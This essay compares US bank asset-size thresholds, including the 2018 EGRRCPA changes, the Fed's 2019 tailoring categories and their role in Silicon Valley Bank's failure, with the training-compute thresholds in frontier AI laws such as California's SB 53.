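# Asset-Size Thresholds in Bank Reporting and Compute Thresholds for Frontier AI

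## Why do regulators tie reporting duties to a single number?

A bright-line threshold is a fixed number that decides whether a legal duty applies, with no judgement about the individual case. US banking law sets many such thresholds in total assets, and the most important one for a growing regional bank is currently $100 billion. A bank that crosses it enters Category IV, the lowest tier of stricter federal rules for large banks. Pinnacle Financial and Synovus Financial, which merged in January 2026, had averaged $55.7 billion and $60.4 billion in assets respectively in the third quarter of 2025. Together they hold $117.2 billion, and according to *Pinnacle-Synovus merger could create cat IV bank by year-end*, a report from the trade publication Risk.net, the merged bank would probably cross the threshold at the end of the year. Preparing to cross is expensive. American Banker's *These banks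 are nearing $100B of assets* reports that Comerica, then also approaching the threshold, expected to spend about $50 million on technology and infrastructure as part of its preparations.

Laws on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, set thresholds in arithmetic operations instead of dollars. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to developers of models that take more than 10^26 operations to train. The total includes later rounds of training as well as the original run, as the law firm Orrick explains in *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). A developer that uses 9 × 10^25 operations on the original run is below the threshold, but if it uses another 2 × 10^25 to make the model better at software, the total rises to 1.1 × 10^26 and the company becomes a frontier developer. The Future of Privacy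 Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists the act's main duties as publishing information about models and safety practices and reporting critical safety incidents. New York and Illinois have since enacted frontier AI laws, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's.

In both fields, the government wants information that companies have and it lacks. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for use in later policy. But reports take effort to write and read, so legislators have to decide who must file them.

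### What banks report, and to whom

A bank's balance sheet lists what it owns and what it owes on a given day. Its assets are the loans it has made to households and firms, its bonds and its cash. The thresholds use the total value of these assets. The bank owes customers the deposits in their current and savings accounts, and it owes other lenders the rest of what it has borrowed. Its capital, which absorbs losses, is its assets minus these debts. A bank with $100 billion in assets, $80 billion in deposits and $10 billion in other debts has $10 billion in capital, which a 10% fall in the value of its assets would wipe out. A bank can also fail by running short of cash when too many customers leave together, because depositors can usually ask for their money at once, while loans and bonds take years to pay out. Two banks with the same total assets may differ widely in both their capital and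 their risk of running short of cash.

JPMorgan Chase Bank had $3.75 trillion in assets at the end of 2025, according to a list of banks from the CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator. The $100 billion threshold is less than 3 per cent of that.

Every quarter, banks send their regulators a balance sheet and an income statement in a standard format, and bigger institutions send more. Supervisors at the Federal Reserve (the Fed, the US central bank), other federal agencies and the states read these reports, examine the banks and can order them to fix problems. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures deposits, requires banks above a certain size to file an annual report with audited accounts. That threshold rose from $500 million to $1 billion in assets in January 2026, according to the accounting firm CBH. A bank with $700 million in assets therefore no longer had to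 file the report, even though the bank itself had not changed.

### What it means to train a model

A general-purpose AI model, or foundation model, is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, which are set by training. A computer gives the model a stretch of text, compares its guess at the next word with the actual next word, and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the guess. It repeats this over trillions of words. Most developers then train the model further. They may fine-tune it on a smaller, chosen set of examples, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the score for each attempt guides the next adjustment. The finished model can translate, write software or answer medical questions, though nobody built it specifically for any of these tasks.

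Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as a single multiplication. A common rule of thumb for the original training run is six operations per parameter for each word or word fragment in the training text. A model with one trillion parameters and 17 trillion fragments of training text therefore takes about 10^26 operations. A chip that completes 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to perform them, and ten thousand such chips running without a pause would need about four months. A regulator can learn from the total how much computation went into a model, but nothing directly about what the model can do.

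### Rules and standards

A legislature could require detailed reports from any bank whose failure would endanger others, without setting a numerical threshold, and leave regulators and courts to decide which banks those are. Legal scholars call such an instruction a standard, and the numerical alternative a rule. Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, distinguishes the two purely by timing. Lawmakers give a rule its content before anyone acts, while a standard gets its content afterwards, from whoever judges the case. In his example of water pollution, a rule lists the substances that nobody may release, while a standard forbids the release of hazardous substances and leaves a court to decide later whether a particular substance was hazardous.

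A rule takes more work to write than a standard because it requires research beforehand, but companies and officials then need less work each time they consult it. Kaplow (1992) argues in *Rules Versus Standards* that companies also comply better with a law when they can easily work out in advance how it applies. Since the legislature writes a rule only once and each later use takes less work, he concludes that rules suit conduct that happens often, while standards suit conduct so varied that any one situation is rare.

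The savings from a numerical threshold go mostly to firms far below it. Thousands of small banks and software firms can learn from one figure that they have no reporting duty, without paying a lawyer to argue that they are harmless. Frontier AI can still look like a poor candidate for a rule, because only a handful of companies train the largest models and their methods keep changing, but few banks hold $100 billion either. Firms near the threshold also benefit, because they can tell in advance whether they will cross it. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, points out that a developer can estimate training compute before the run begins. Toner and Fist, reporting on workshops that two Washington research centres held on frontier AI regulation, add that compute is fairly easy to define, measure and verify.

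Lawmakers also use a single number because they distrust discretion. Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, compares a police officer who may ticket only drivers exceeding 55 miles an hour with one who is told to ensure safe driving. The first cannot choose the limit or let a favoured driver off, while the second decides nearly everything. A bank supervisor applying a standard is in the second officer's position, so every bank has reason to lobby for a lenient decision. Letting companies judge themselves does not help either. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), commissioned by the state's governor, cites earlier AI policy in New York as a warning that when companies alone determine whether they are in scope, a policy may fail because so many do nothing.

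### What a bright line gets wrong

The single number is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the risk the law is meant to address. Total assets stand in for the damage a bank's failure would do. Training compute is a less direct proxy because it stands in for a model's capabilities, which in turn stand in for the risk. *Legal Considerations* warns that definitions with nested proxies are especially likely to diverge from their purpose.

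Even a good proxy produces errors at the threshold. Bommasani and colleagues write that "Most risks vary continuously, whereas thresholds set discrete boundaries". A bank with $99.9 billion in assets poses almost the same risk as one with $100.1 billion, but the law treats them differently. Errors further from the threshold come from the proxy itself. Schauer gives the example of a minimum driving age. Legislators who set it at sixteen know that some fifteen-year-olds would drive responsibly and that some adults do not. The rule is over-inclusive because it bars careful fifteen-year-olds, who pose little risk, and under-inclusive because it lets reckless adults drive.

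A hypothetical country with twenty banks shows how the two errors trade off. Nine of the banks would each seriously harm others if they failed, and the other eleven would not. Legislators cannot tell in advance which banks are which, so they use asset size and are considering three possible thresholds.

| Line | Banks that must report | Harmless banks among them (over-inclusion) | Dangerous banks left out (under-inclusion) |
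|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | 14 | 5 | 0 |
| $100 billion | 8 | 2 | 3 |
| $250 billion | 3 | 0 | 6 |

No asset threshold can catch every dangerous bank and exempt every harmless one, because larger banks are not always more dangerous. The best threshold depends on how much each kind of error costs. Suppose the lowest of three thresholds leads to five needless reports, the middle one to two needless reports and three missing ones, and the highest to six missing reports. If a needless report costs $1 million and a missing one $10 million, the errors cost $5 million at the lowest threshold, $32 million at the middle one and $60 million at the highest. If a much heavier duty costs each harmless bank $20 million instead, the totals become $100 million, $70 million and $60 million, and the highest threshold is the cheapest. A light duty to hand over information can therefore justify a lower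 threshold than a heavy duty to hold more capital.

Letting officials correct a threshold's mistakes one by one would weaken it as a rule. Schauer argues that a rule is only a rule if officials follow it even where it gives the wrong result, and that an official who departs from it whenever its purpose points elsewhere is back to judging individual cases. Still, he thinks admitting a guide dog to a restaurant despite a "No dogs allowed" sign seems a smaller assertion of power than stretching the sign to cover bears. By the same reasoning, a regulator that excuses a harmless bank above the threshold claims less authority than one that imposes the duty on a dangerous bank below it, although Schauer cautions that this ordering depends on a view about which misuse of power is worse. In *Problems with Rules*, Sunstein (1995) is more willing to let officials and citizens soften rules, and treats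 such revision as legitimate.

Predictability also has a drawback, because a company that knows exactly where a duty starts can arrange to stay below it. US financial institutions must report transactions above $10,000, and Toner and Fist write that many people and businesses responded by splitting large payments into smaller ones. The two expect AI developers to become similarly inventive in how they count compute if strict duties depend on it.

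### The five parts of a threshold

Bommasani and colleagues define a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity with a value and puts those above the value under more scrutiny. The rule has three parts: the quantity measured, the level, and the duties that follow. In practice, much also depends on how officials count the quantity and update the level.

Lawmakers have tied duties to many quantities. Federal labour law exempts some businesses with less than $500,000 in yearly revenue from record-keeping, and the European Union places extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users there. Lawmakers choose a quantity based on what worries them and what they can measure.

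Regulators often set the threshold based on which companies they want to exempt. A California Legislature analysis of an earlier version of SB 53 includes a supporting statement that a threshold of 10^26 operations would limit the bill to well-resourced frontier companies, which were spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training. This argument is about which companies can afford to comply, and it doesn't show that models become dangerous at that threshold.

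Threshold rules also specify the period over which size is measured and which companies are included. The test for banks uses a four-quarter average, which delays the effect of a sudden jump. A bank that goes from $60 billion to $117 billion in a merger averages about $74 billion after one quarter at the new size, $89 billion after two and $103 billion after three. A parent company must also include its subsidiaries' assets, so it cannot reduce its total by dividing itself up. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Categorization of banking organizations*, in the version for companies that own savings institutions, requires companies averaging $100 billion or more to determine their category at least quarterly. Training compute, by contrast, accumulates over the life of one model and never falls. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) does include affiliates when counting revenue,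 and it defines an affiliate as any person who controls the developer, is under its control or shares a controlling owner with it.

Crossing a threshold can trigger anything from one extra form to a full set of capital and liquidity rules, and lawmakers can combine several thresholds. Under SB 53, a developer whose model passes 10^26 operations has basic duties, and has additional ones if its annual revenue also exceeds $500 million, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

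Updating a threshold requires deciding who may change it. An agency can usually amend its own regulation faster than a legislature can amend a statute, but *Legal Considerations* notes that a statute is harder to overturn in court. The Fed plans to raise its size thresholds for banks, as Berry (2026) reported in *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision*. It is also considering adjusting, every five years, the fixed dollar amounts in the regulations that it alone controls, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). In California, the earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust the bill's scope. Under the enacted law, the state's Department of Technology recommends to the legislature each year whether to change the definitions, and the legislature decides. Bommasani and colleagues also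 want lawmakers to provide for replacing the quantity itself when it stops tracking the risk.

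## What did the 2018 law and the 2019 rule change for banks?

The main threshold for stricter federal bank rules used to be $50 billion in total assets. Congress set it in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, its response to the financial crisis of 2007–2009. Section 165 of the act required the Fed to write enhanced prudential standards, which covered capital, liquidity, stress testing and risk management, for every bank holding company (a parent company that owns one or more banks) of at least that size. The standards applied automatically, as the Congressional Research Service's *Enhanced Prudential Regulation of Large Banks* explains, so the Fed did not have to show that a particular company was dangerous. Some duties applied to any financial company with more than $10 billion in assets, including a yearly stress test in which the company calculated its own losses and remaining capital in a hypothetical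 severe downturn.

Critics thought the $50 billion threshold covered too many banks. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act (P.L. 115-174)* (2018), supporters of the law that raised it saw necessary and targeted relief that would help the economy grow, while opponents saw a needless retreat from Dodd-Frank that would benefit large and profitable banks. Some people who later commented on the Fed's plans argued that banks with less than $250 billion in assets were smaller and less complex than the biggest banks, and that stress tests cost them too much to be worthwhile.

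The old regime already treated banks above $50 billion in assets differently from one another, because Dodd-Frank allowed the Fed to tailor its rules to a company's size and risk. For example, the Fed applied its main liquidity rule at full strength only to banks with at least $250 billion in assets or $10 billion in foreign exposure, and at 70% strength to other holding companies above $50 billion.

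### What Congress changed

The Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act (EGRRCPA), *Public Law 115–174* (2018), became law on 24 May 2018. Section 401 raised the general threshold for enhanced prudential standards from $50 billion to $250 billion. It also changed a "may" in Dodd-Frank to "shall", which required the Fed to adjust its standards to the size and risk of each company or group of companies. This practice, known as tailoring, had previously been optional.

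As soon as the act became law, holding companies with less than $100 billion in assets no longer had to meet the enhanced standards or file a resolution plan, which sets out how a company could go through bankruptcy quickly without harming the financial system. The Congressional Research Service counted five domestic banks with between $50 billion and $100 billion. One requirement still applies to banks of that size, which is that a publicly traded holding company with at least $50 billion must have a risk committee. Congress raised that threshold from $10 billion.

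The automatic standards lapsed eighteen months later, in November 2019, for companies with between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets. The Congressional Research Service counted 11 such companies. The Fed could bring back any of the standards, by an order for one company or a rule for many, if it determined that the standard was appropriate to limit risks to the country's financial stability or to keep the companies safe and sound. It also had to consider the companies' capital structure, riskiness, complexity, financial activities and size. Congress made one standard mandatory, requiring the Fed to run its own stress tests of these companies "on a periodic basis".

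Companies with $250 billion or more in assets stayed under the enhanced standards, but with lighter stress testing. Congress cut the test scenarios from three to two by dropping the middle one, called "adverse". It also replaced the fixed timetable for company-run tests with a requirement that they be "periodic", and raised the asset threshold for those tests from $10 billion to $250 billion. The act treats any bank that regulators have identified as a global systemically important bank (GSIB) as if it had at least $250 billion in assets.

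Section 401 also does not limit a federal banking agency's power to act for the safe and sound operation of a bank it supervises. Examiners could still inspect a $90 billion or $200 billion bank and order it to fix problems, even where a particular enhanced standard no longer applied.

### The Fed's four categories

The Fed then had to decide how to treat companies with between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets. Its *Prudential Standards for Large Bank Holding Companies, Savings and Loan Holding Companies* (2019) sorts every large US banking organisation into one of four categories. The Fed adopted this tailoring rule on 10 October 2019, and it took effect on 31 December. A companion rule, *Changes to Applicability Thresholds for Regulatory Capital and Liquidity Requirements* (2019), uses the same categories for capital and liquidity. The Fed issued it with the Office of the Comptroller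 of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC).

The liquidity coverage ratio (LCR) in the companion rule divides a bank's easily sold assets by the net cash it would expect to lose during a 30-day stress period. Under the full requirement, the ratio must be at least 100%. Banks in all four categories also report liquidity data to the Fed on Form FR 2052a.

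| Category | Which US banks | Fed's stress test | Bank's own stress test | LCR | FR 2052a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | GSIBs | Every year | Every year | Full | Daily |
| II | $700 billion in assets, or $75 billion in cross-border activity | Every year | Every year | Full | Daily |
| III | $250 billion in assets, or $75 billion in short-term wholesale funding, nonbank assets or off-balance-sheet exposure | Every year | Published every two years | 85%, or full with $75 billion in short-term wholesale funding | Monthly, or daily with $75 billion in short-term wholesale funding |
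| IV | Other banks with $100 billion in assets | Every two years | None | None, or 70% with $50 billion in short-term wholesale funding | Monthly |

Four of the measures in the table can move a bank with more than $100 billion in assets into a higher category than its total assets would. Cross-border activity is what foreigners owe a bank plus what it owes them. The Fed treats it as a sign of complexity, because a failing bank may be unable to move money out of another country. Short-term wholesale funding is money due within a year that a bank gets from large or professional lenders and from some deposits placed through brokers. The calculation gives more weight to less stable kinds. Nonbank assets belong to subsidiaries that are not banks, such as securities dealers, which often face lighter regulation. Off-balance-sheet exposure covers commitments that do not yet appear among a bank's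 assets, such as companies' undrawn credit lines.

A high level on any one measure is enough to put a bank under stricter rules. A bank with $120 billion in assets and $80 billion in cross-border activity falls into Category II, although its assets are far below $700 billion. One commenter asked for a weighted average of the measures instead, but the Fed replied that each represents a different kind of risk and that a high level of any one justifies stricter rules. It chose $75 billion as the threshold because that is a large share of assets for banks in this range, from 30% at a $250 billion bank to 75% at a $100 billion one.

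The thresholds are bright lines, and the Fed defended keeping them that way. Commenters had asked it to make exceptions for individual banks, for instance when a customer's transaction briefly pushed one over a threshold. The Fed refused because case-by-case adjustments would make the framework less transparent and predictable. It also declined to raise the thresholds automatically with inflation or economic growth, and promised periodic reviews instead. Its plans to raise them came years later, in 2026.

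### How a bank changes category

A bank enters a stricter category when its average assets over the previous four quarters reach the threshold. Suppose a bank reports assets of $85 billion, $95 billion, $105 billion and $115 billion in successive quarters. Its assets pass $100 billion in the third quarter, but the average reaches $100 billion only in the fourth. If the fourth quarter ends on 31 December, the bank must generally comply with Category IV from 1 April, the start of the second quarter after the change. That is at least two full quarters after its assets passed $100 billion. A bank that has reported for less than a year uses the average of the quarters it has reported.

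Leaving a category is harder, because the bank must have reported figures below the threshold in each of the four preceding quarters. A bank that reports $104 billion, $97 billion, $96 billion and $95 billion has an average of $98 billion but stays in Category IV, because the first figure is above $100 billion. If it reports less than $100 billion again in the next quarter, it can leave.

The Fed used an average so that a temporary jump would not change a bank's duties. Several commenters thought the time to prepare was too short and asked for at least 18 months to comply with a stricter category. The Fed kept its timetable, although some requirements have their own transition periods.

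### A $200 billion bank before and after

Under the 2019 rule, a domestic bank with about $200 billion in assets falls into Category IV if it has less than $10 billion in foreign exposure, less than $50 billion in short-term wholesale funding, and less than $75 billion on each of its other measures.

| Requirement | Before | After | Who made the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fed's stress test | Every year | Every two years | Congress required periodic tests; the Fed chose two years |
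| Bank's own stress test | Twice a year | None | Congress ended the automatic duty; the Fed did not restore it |
| LCR | 70% of the full requirement | None | The Fed, in the joint rule |
| Internal liquidity stress test | Monthly | Quarterly | The Fed |
| Liquidity data (FR 2052a) | Monthly | Monthly | The Fed kept it |
| Capital and stress-test data (FR Y-14) | Required | Required | The Fed kept it |
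| Resolution plan under Dodd-Frank | Required | None | Congress ended the automatic duty; the Fed did not restore it |
| Option to leave unrealised securities losses out of capital | Available | Available | No change |

The largest cut to the liquidity rules was the removal of the LCR. If the bank expected to lose $40 billion in a 30-day stress, the full ratio would require $40 billion in easily sold assets and the 70% version $28 billion. After 2019 the ratio no longer applied to the bank. It still had to keep a buffer of liquid assets, but it set the size using its own stress tests instead of a standard formula. Section 401 did not remove the ratio. Congress did change the LCR in section 403 of the same act, where it told regulators to count certain municipal bonds as easily sold assets, so it plainly knew how to change the ratio when it wanted to.

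The option on securities losses concerns bonds that a bank may sell before they mature. These bonds lose market value when interest rates rise. If a bank has $10 billion in capital and its bonds have lost $1 billion in value, it can report $10 billion in capital with the option and about $9 billion without it, leaving taxes aside. A bank that has taken the option counts the loss in its regulatory capital when it sells the bonds. Most banks of this size had the option before 2019. The joint rule mainly extended it to banks with between $250 billion and $700 billion in assets, but also to smaller banks that had been ineligible because of their foreign exposure.

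The rules for resolution plans changed in much the same way as those for banks' own stress tests. Congress raised the general threshold to $250 billion but let the Fed apply the requirement to banks with $100 billion or more (Federal Reserve and FDIC, *Resolution Plans Required*, 2019). Under the final rule, banks below $250 billion became exempt unless they met certain risk criteria, according to Orrick's summary (2019). The exemption did not affect a separate FDIC rule on plans for large insured banks (Federal Reserve, 2019).

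Supervisors lost less information than the public did. The Fed kept the monthly liquidity form to monitor the cash flows of Category IV banks, and it kept the FR Y-14 reports because it needed their data for its stress tests. It gave Category IV banks ten days after the end of the month to send the liquidity data, whereas many larger banks have two. Depositors and investors in Category IV banks lost the quarterly disclosures required of banks subject to the LCR and the published results of the banks' own stress tests. They also got the results of the Fed's test half as often.

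### What every bank still files

The 2018 act and the 2019 rules left the Call Report in place. Every insured bank still files these quarterly accounts, though the smallest banks may use a shorter form. Regulators publish each bank's report. For most bonds, it gives both the cost on the bank's books and the current market value, so a reader can work out losses that the bank has left out of its regulatory capital.

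Larger holding companies also file consolidated accounts with the Fed on form FR Y-9C, and publicly traded companies must give investors regular accounts under securities law. The Fed's rule removed three forms for holding companies below $100 billion: the FR Y-14, the FR 2052a and the FR Y-15, which collects the measures of size, funding and complexity used to assign categories. A company of $90 billion therefore stopped sending the Fed detailed liquidity data on a standard form, while its bank continued to send and publish quarterly accounts. At the time, the Fed observed that companies below $100 billion held far more liquid assets than their old buffer rules had required. That suggests the rules were not forcing them to hold much extra, but it did not guarantee that they would keep holding as much.

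### The arguments over the Fed's choices

Commenters disagreed about how much freedom Congress had given the Fed. Some argued that EGRRCPA required no change to the standards for companies above $100 billion. Others argued that Congress had meant to free companies below $250 billion from most of the standards, and that the Fed could not impose them on a company merely because it was large. The Fed took a position in between. It pointed out that the act gives the Fed discretion starting at $100 billion, lists size among the factors the Fed must weigh, and allows the Fed to set standards for a whole class of companies.

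In *Opening Statement by Chair Jerome H. Powell* (2019), Powell described the Fed's final rules as an application of the discretion that Congress had granted it. The transcript of the Federal Reserve's *Open Board Meeting* (2019) gives the main argument for the new categories, which was that size would remain a key factor, but that also considering cross-border activity and funding that might be withdrawn suddenly would give a fuller picture of a bank's risk.

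To justify keeping any special rules at $100 billion, the Fed also had to defend its use of size as a proxy. It reported a correlation of more than 90% between a bank's total assets and its trading assets, which it treated as a sign of complexity. It also cited staff research covering almost six decades on how the failures of larger and smaller banks affect the economy. The staff measured stress by the logarithm of deposits at failed banks. Critics called this measure flawed and thought the study left out other causes of economic decline. The Fed answered that using plain dollars would have let the failures of 2008 and 2009 dominate the results. Its evidence supports a link between a bank's size and the damage its failure does, but is weaker evidence about which banks are likely to fail, since a large, simple bank can still lose its depositors.

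Some commenters objected to stress testing Category IV banks only every two years because they feared the banks would take on more risk in the years without a test. One wanted the Fed to leave the existing rules in place for a full business cycle before reducing them. The Fed replied that its supervisors would continue to examine these banks' capital every year and that it could order more frequent tests if a bank's condition called for them. Protection in the off years therefore depends on supervisors noticing a problem and choosing to act on it, a form of discretion that a fixed timetable avoids.

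Fed governor Lael Brainard voted against the plan at both stages. The Fed proposed the new categories on 31 October 2018 by a vote of 3–1 (regreport.info, *Fed proposes revised standards, capital requirements for big banks; Brainard dissents*, 2018) and adopted the final rules by 4–1 (regreport.info, *Fed adopts three rules*, 2019). In her *Statement on Proposals to Modify Enhanced Prudential Standards for Large Banking Organizations* (2018), Brainard said she had hoped to support changes for simpler domestic banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets. She objected that the proposals also relaxed rules for banks with between $250 billion and $700 billion, which Congress had left under the enhanced standards.

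In her second dissent, *Statement by Governor Lael Brainard*, Brainard (2019) gave dollar figures for the changes. For banks with $250 billion to $700 billion in assets, the new rules lowered the LCR requirement by $34 billion and capital requirements by $9 billion. Banks with $100 billion to $250 billion, which together held $1.9 trillion, no longer had to meet an LCR requirement of $167 billion, or nearly 9% of their total assets. She accepted that these smaller banks would hold liquidity buffers based on their own stress tests, but argued that outsiders could not check such buffers as easily as the LCR. She also thought the timing was wrong, because banks were profitable and lending freely, and no downturn had yet tested the rules written after the crisis.

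The Fed expected its tailoring rule to cut compliance costs with minimal effects on safety. It expected less frequent liquidity tests to have little effect on Category IV banks' buffers or their exposure to liquidity risk. That forecast does not cover Brainard's $167 billion figure, because the LCR was in the joint rule. She based her argument on the crisis, when two domestic banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets came under liquidity stress and had to sell themselves to other banks. She concluded that distress at even a simple large bank usually appears first as a shortage of cash. The Fed's majority took a more favourable view, describing Category IV banks in its rule as "less prone to funding disruptions, even under stress conditions". That judgement looked much weaker after the run on Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023.

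## Did the higher thresholds hide Silicon Valley Bank's risks?

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology and life-science start-ups and the venture capital funds behind them. These customers had a lot of cash to deposit in 2020 and 2021, and the bank's parent group tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. SVB put much of the money into long-term government and mortgage bonds. When interest rates rose in 2022, the bonds lost value and the start-ups began to draw down their deposits. On 8 March 2023 the parent company announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise $2.25 billion in new capital. About 94% of the bank's deposits were above the federal insurance limit, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money before others did. According to *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), by the Federal Reserve's Office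 of Inspector General (OIG), customers withdrew $42 billion on 9 March and asked for another $100 billion the next day, when California's bank regulator closed SVB. The FDIC later estimated the cost to its insurance fund at about $16.1 billion.

The claim that higher thresholds hid SVB's risks rests partly on timing. SVB had about $50 billion in assets when Congress raised the threshold from $50 billion, so nearly all of its growth happened under the lighter rules. But the claim holds only if the dropped requirements would have exposed the bank's problems to someone who would then have acted.

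### When the duties reached the bank

SVB had just over $50 billion in assets at the start of 2018, almost $70 billion in 2019 and $113 billion at the end of 2020. It grew to about $161 billion in June 2021, $208.6 billion that December and $217 billion in March 2022, then shrank slightly. The bank held more than 98% of the group's assets, so these figures are close to the group totals that the law uses.

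Because SVB was growing so fast, the four-quarter average that decides entry to Category IV lagged well behind its actual assets. At the end of 2020 SVB was already above the $100 billion threshold, but its average could have reached that level only if the three previous quarter-ends had averaged almost $96 billion, which is implausible for a bank that had less than $70 billion in 2019. By June 2021 the average was certainly above the threshold. Even if SVB had held only $70 billion the previous September and had not grown between December and March, its average would have been $114 billion. The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its own review dates the crossing to June 2021, when SVB's assets were about 60% above the threshold.

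A bank that entered the category did not have to meet all of its requirements at once. The Federal Reserve compared the rules that applied to SVB with those that would have applied without the 2018 and 2019 changes.

| Duty | What happened | Under the old rules |
|---|---|---|
| Stress-test data (FR Y-14) | From 2021 | From 2018 |
| Liquidity data (FR 2052a) | Monthly from January 2022 | Monthly, after passing $50 billion |
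| First capital plan | April 2022 | April 2019 |
| Internal liquidity stress tests | Quarterly from July 2022 | Monthly, after passing $50 billion |
| LCR | 70% version due in October 2023 | Full version, after foreign exposure passed $10 billion in 2020 |
| Bank's own capital stress tests | None after 2018 | Twice a year |
| First stress test by the Fed | Due in 2024 | 2020, then every year |
| Resolution plan for the holding company | None | From July 2019 |

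The higher threshold and the two-year testing cycle together delayed SVB's first Fed stress test by four years, to 2024. A bank that crosses $100 billion by 30 September comes under the stress-test rules on 1 January of the second year after that, which for SVB meant 1 January 2023. The Fed tests Category IV banks only in even-numbered years, which added one year to the three caused by the higher threshold. Annual testing would not have helped, because SVB failed in March 2023, before banks' capital plans for that year were due.

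The old rules also had waiting periods. Under them, SVB would have waited until 2020 for its first test after outgrowing the $50 billion threshold in 2018. Such a delay matters little for a bank that grows by 5% a year, but SVB doubled in size during 2021 and the first months of 2022 while it waited.

### What the old rules would have required

Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, ordered a review three days after the failure. Fed staff who had not supervised SVB wrote it in less than seven weeks. They warned in the Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) that they had the benefit of hindsight and that a longer review might lead to different conclusions.

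The Federal Reserve (2023) published four findings on 28 April. It found that SVB's directors and managers had failed to manage the bank's risks. Supervisors had not grasped how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew. When they found problems, they did not make the bank fix them quickly enough. Finally, the Fed's tailoring of its rules after EGRRCPA and its less assertive approach to supervision had made it harder to supervise the bank well.

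To see what tailoring had changed, the reviewers applied the old rules to the data SVB had sent the Fed. The bank would have fallen short of the full LCR at the end of every month from March 2022 to February 2023. Its ratio would have been 99.3% in March, a low of 73.2% in September, about 91% in December and 82.6% in February. It would have needed about $8 billion more in easily sold assets to reach 100% in December, and about $14 billion more in February.

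This is the best evidence that the changes mattered, but it depends on SVB's foreign exposure, which had little to do with why the bank failed. SVB never had the $250 billion in assets that used to trigger the full ratio, and would have faced it only because its foreign exposure exceeded $10 billion. With less foreign exposure, it would have faced the 70% version, which the reviewers calculated it would have met in all twelve months. They also acknowledged that under the old rules SVB might have kept its foreign exposure below $10 billion to avoid the full ratio.

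Meeting the full ratio would not have covered the run either. A shortfall of $14 billion at a ratio of 82.6% implies an assumed net outflow of about $80 billion over 30 days, but customers tried to withdraw $142 billion in two days. Federal Financial Analytics (2023) concluded that SVB would have had significant shortfalls of liquidity and capital under the old rules, but that the LCR rule's treatment of uninsured deposits would still have kept its ratio out of a high-risk range.

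The LCR rule might still have changed what the bank did before the run. Quarterly disclosure of the LCR would have forced SVB to fix the shortfall in the spring of 2022 or show it to investors. Selling bonds or raising capital then would have been cheaper than in March 2023, after a year of rising interest rates. The rule also requires banks to test whether they can turn their liquid assets into cash. In 2022, SVB did not test its ability to borrow from the Fed's emergency lending facility, and it could not move collateral there quickly when the run began. The reviewers thought better preparation of this kind would probably not have saved the bank but could have made its failure more orderly.

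The old capital rules would have revealed less. SVB would have had to count unrealised losses on the bonds it classed as available for sale, which would have cut its main measure of capital from $13.7 billion to $11.8 billion at the end of 2022. It would have looked weaker but still comfortably sound, with its capital falling from 12.1% to 10.4% of its risk-weighted assets. The minimum was 7%, including a buffer that banks must hold to pay dividends freely.

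Most of the losses were on bonds that SVB had classed as held to maturity, meaning it intended to keep them until the borrower repaid. Neither the old nor the new rules made banks subtract losses on such bonds from their capital. In February 2023 Fed staff told the Board of Governors that SVB's unrealised losses on all its bonds had equalled 110% of its capital the previous autumn. Losses on the bonds available for sale were only about $2.5 billion at the end of 2022, so the change in the capital rule affected a small part of the total losses.

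The missing stress tests matter less than they seem to, because a test in 2022 would probably have treated SVB's bonds as a source of strength. The Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174* points out that interest rates on government bonds fell and stayed very low in the Fed's severe scenario for that year, which would have raised the value of SVB's bonds.

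The old rules would also have made SVB run its own tests, with scenarios that reflected its particular weaknesses. Barr's reviewers thought this might have helped the bank see those weaknesses. That is possible, but the managers designing the scenarios would have been the same people who began removing the bank's protection against rising rates in March 2022 because they were more worried about falling ones. The regulator's scenario also had rates moving in the wrong direction.

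Barr acknowledged in the review that "higher supervisory and regulatory requirements may not have prevented the firm's failure", though he thought the old rules would probably have made SVB more resilient (quoted in RegReport's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB*). The reviewers' figures support both points. An extra $14 billion in liquid assets and a year's warning would have helped, but $14 billion is small compared with a run of $142 billion.

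### Did tailoring weaken supervision?

The thresholds also affected which supervisors examined SVB. The Fed groups its supervisors by the size of the banks they oversee. In July 2018 it raised the boundary between its regional and large-bank groups from $50 billion to $100 billion to match EGRRCPA. The Fed estimates that this delayed tougher supervision of SVB by at least three years.

Examiners spent less time on SVB as it grew, with hours falling from 7,919 in 2019 to 6,872 in 2020, according to the OIG. They planned their work using a model the Fed developed for community banks with less than $10 billion in assets. For both years, the model recommended 50 hours on liquidity and several thousand on the quality of the bank's loans. The Fed also paused on-site examinations of regional banks at the start of the pandemic and cancelled five at SVB, which it considered low risk because its customers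 did not run hotels or restaurants. After the large-bank group took over, the hours rose to 24,719 in 2022.

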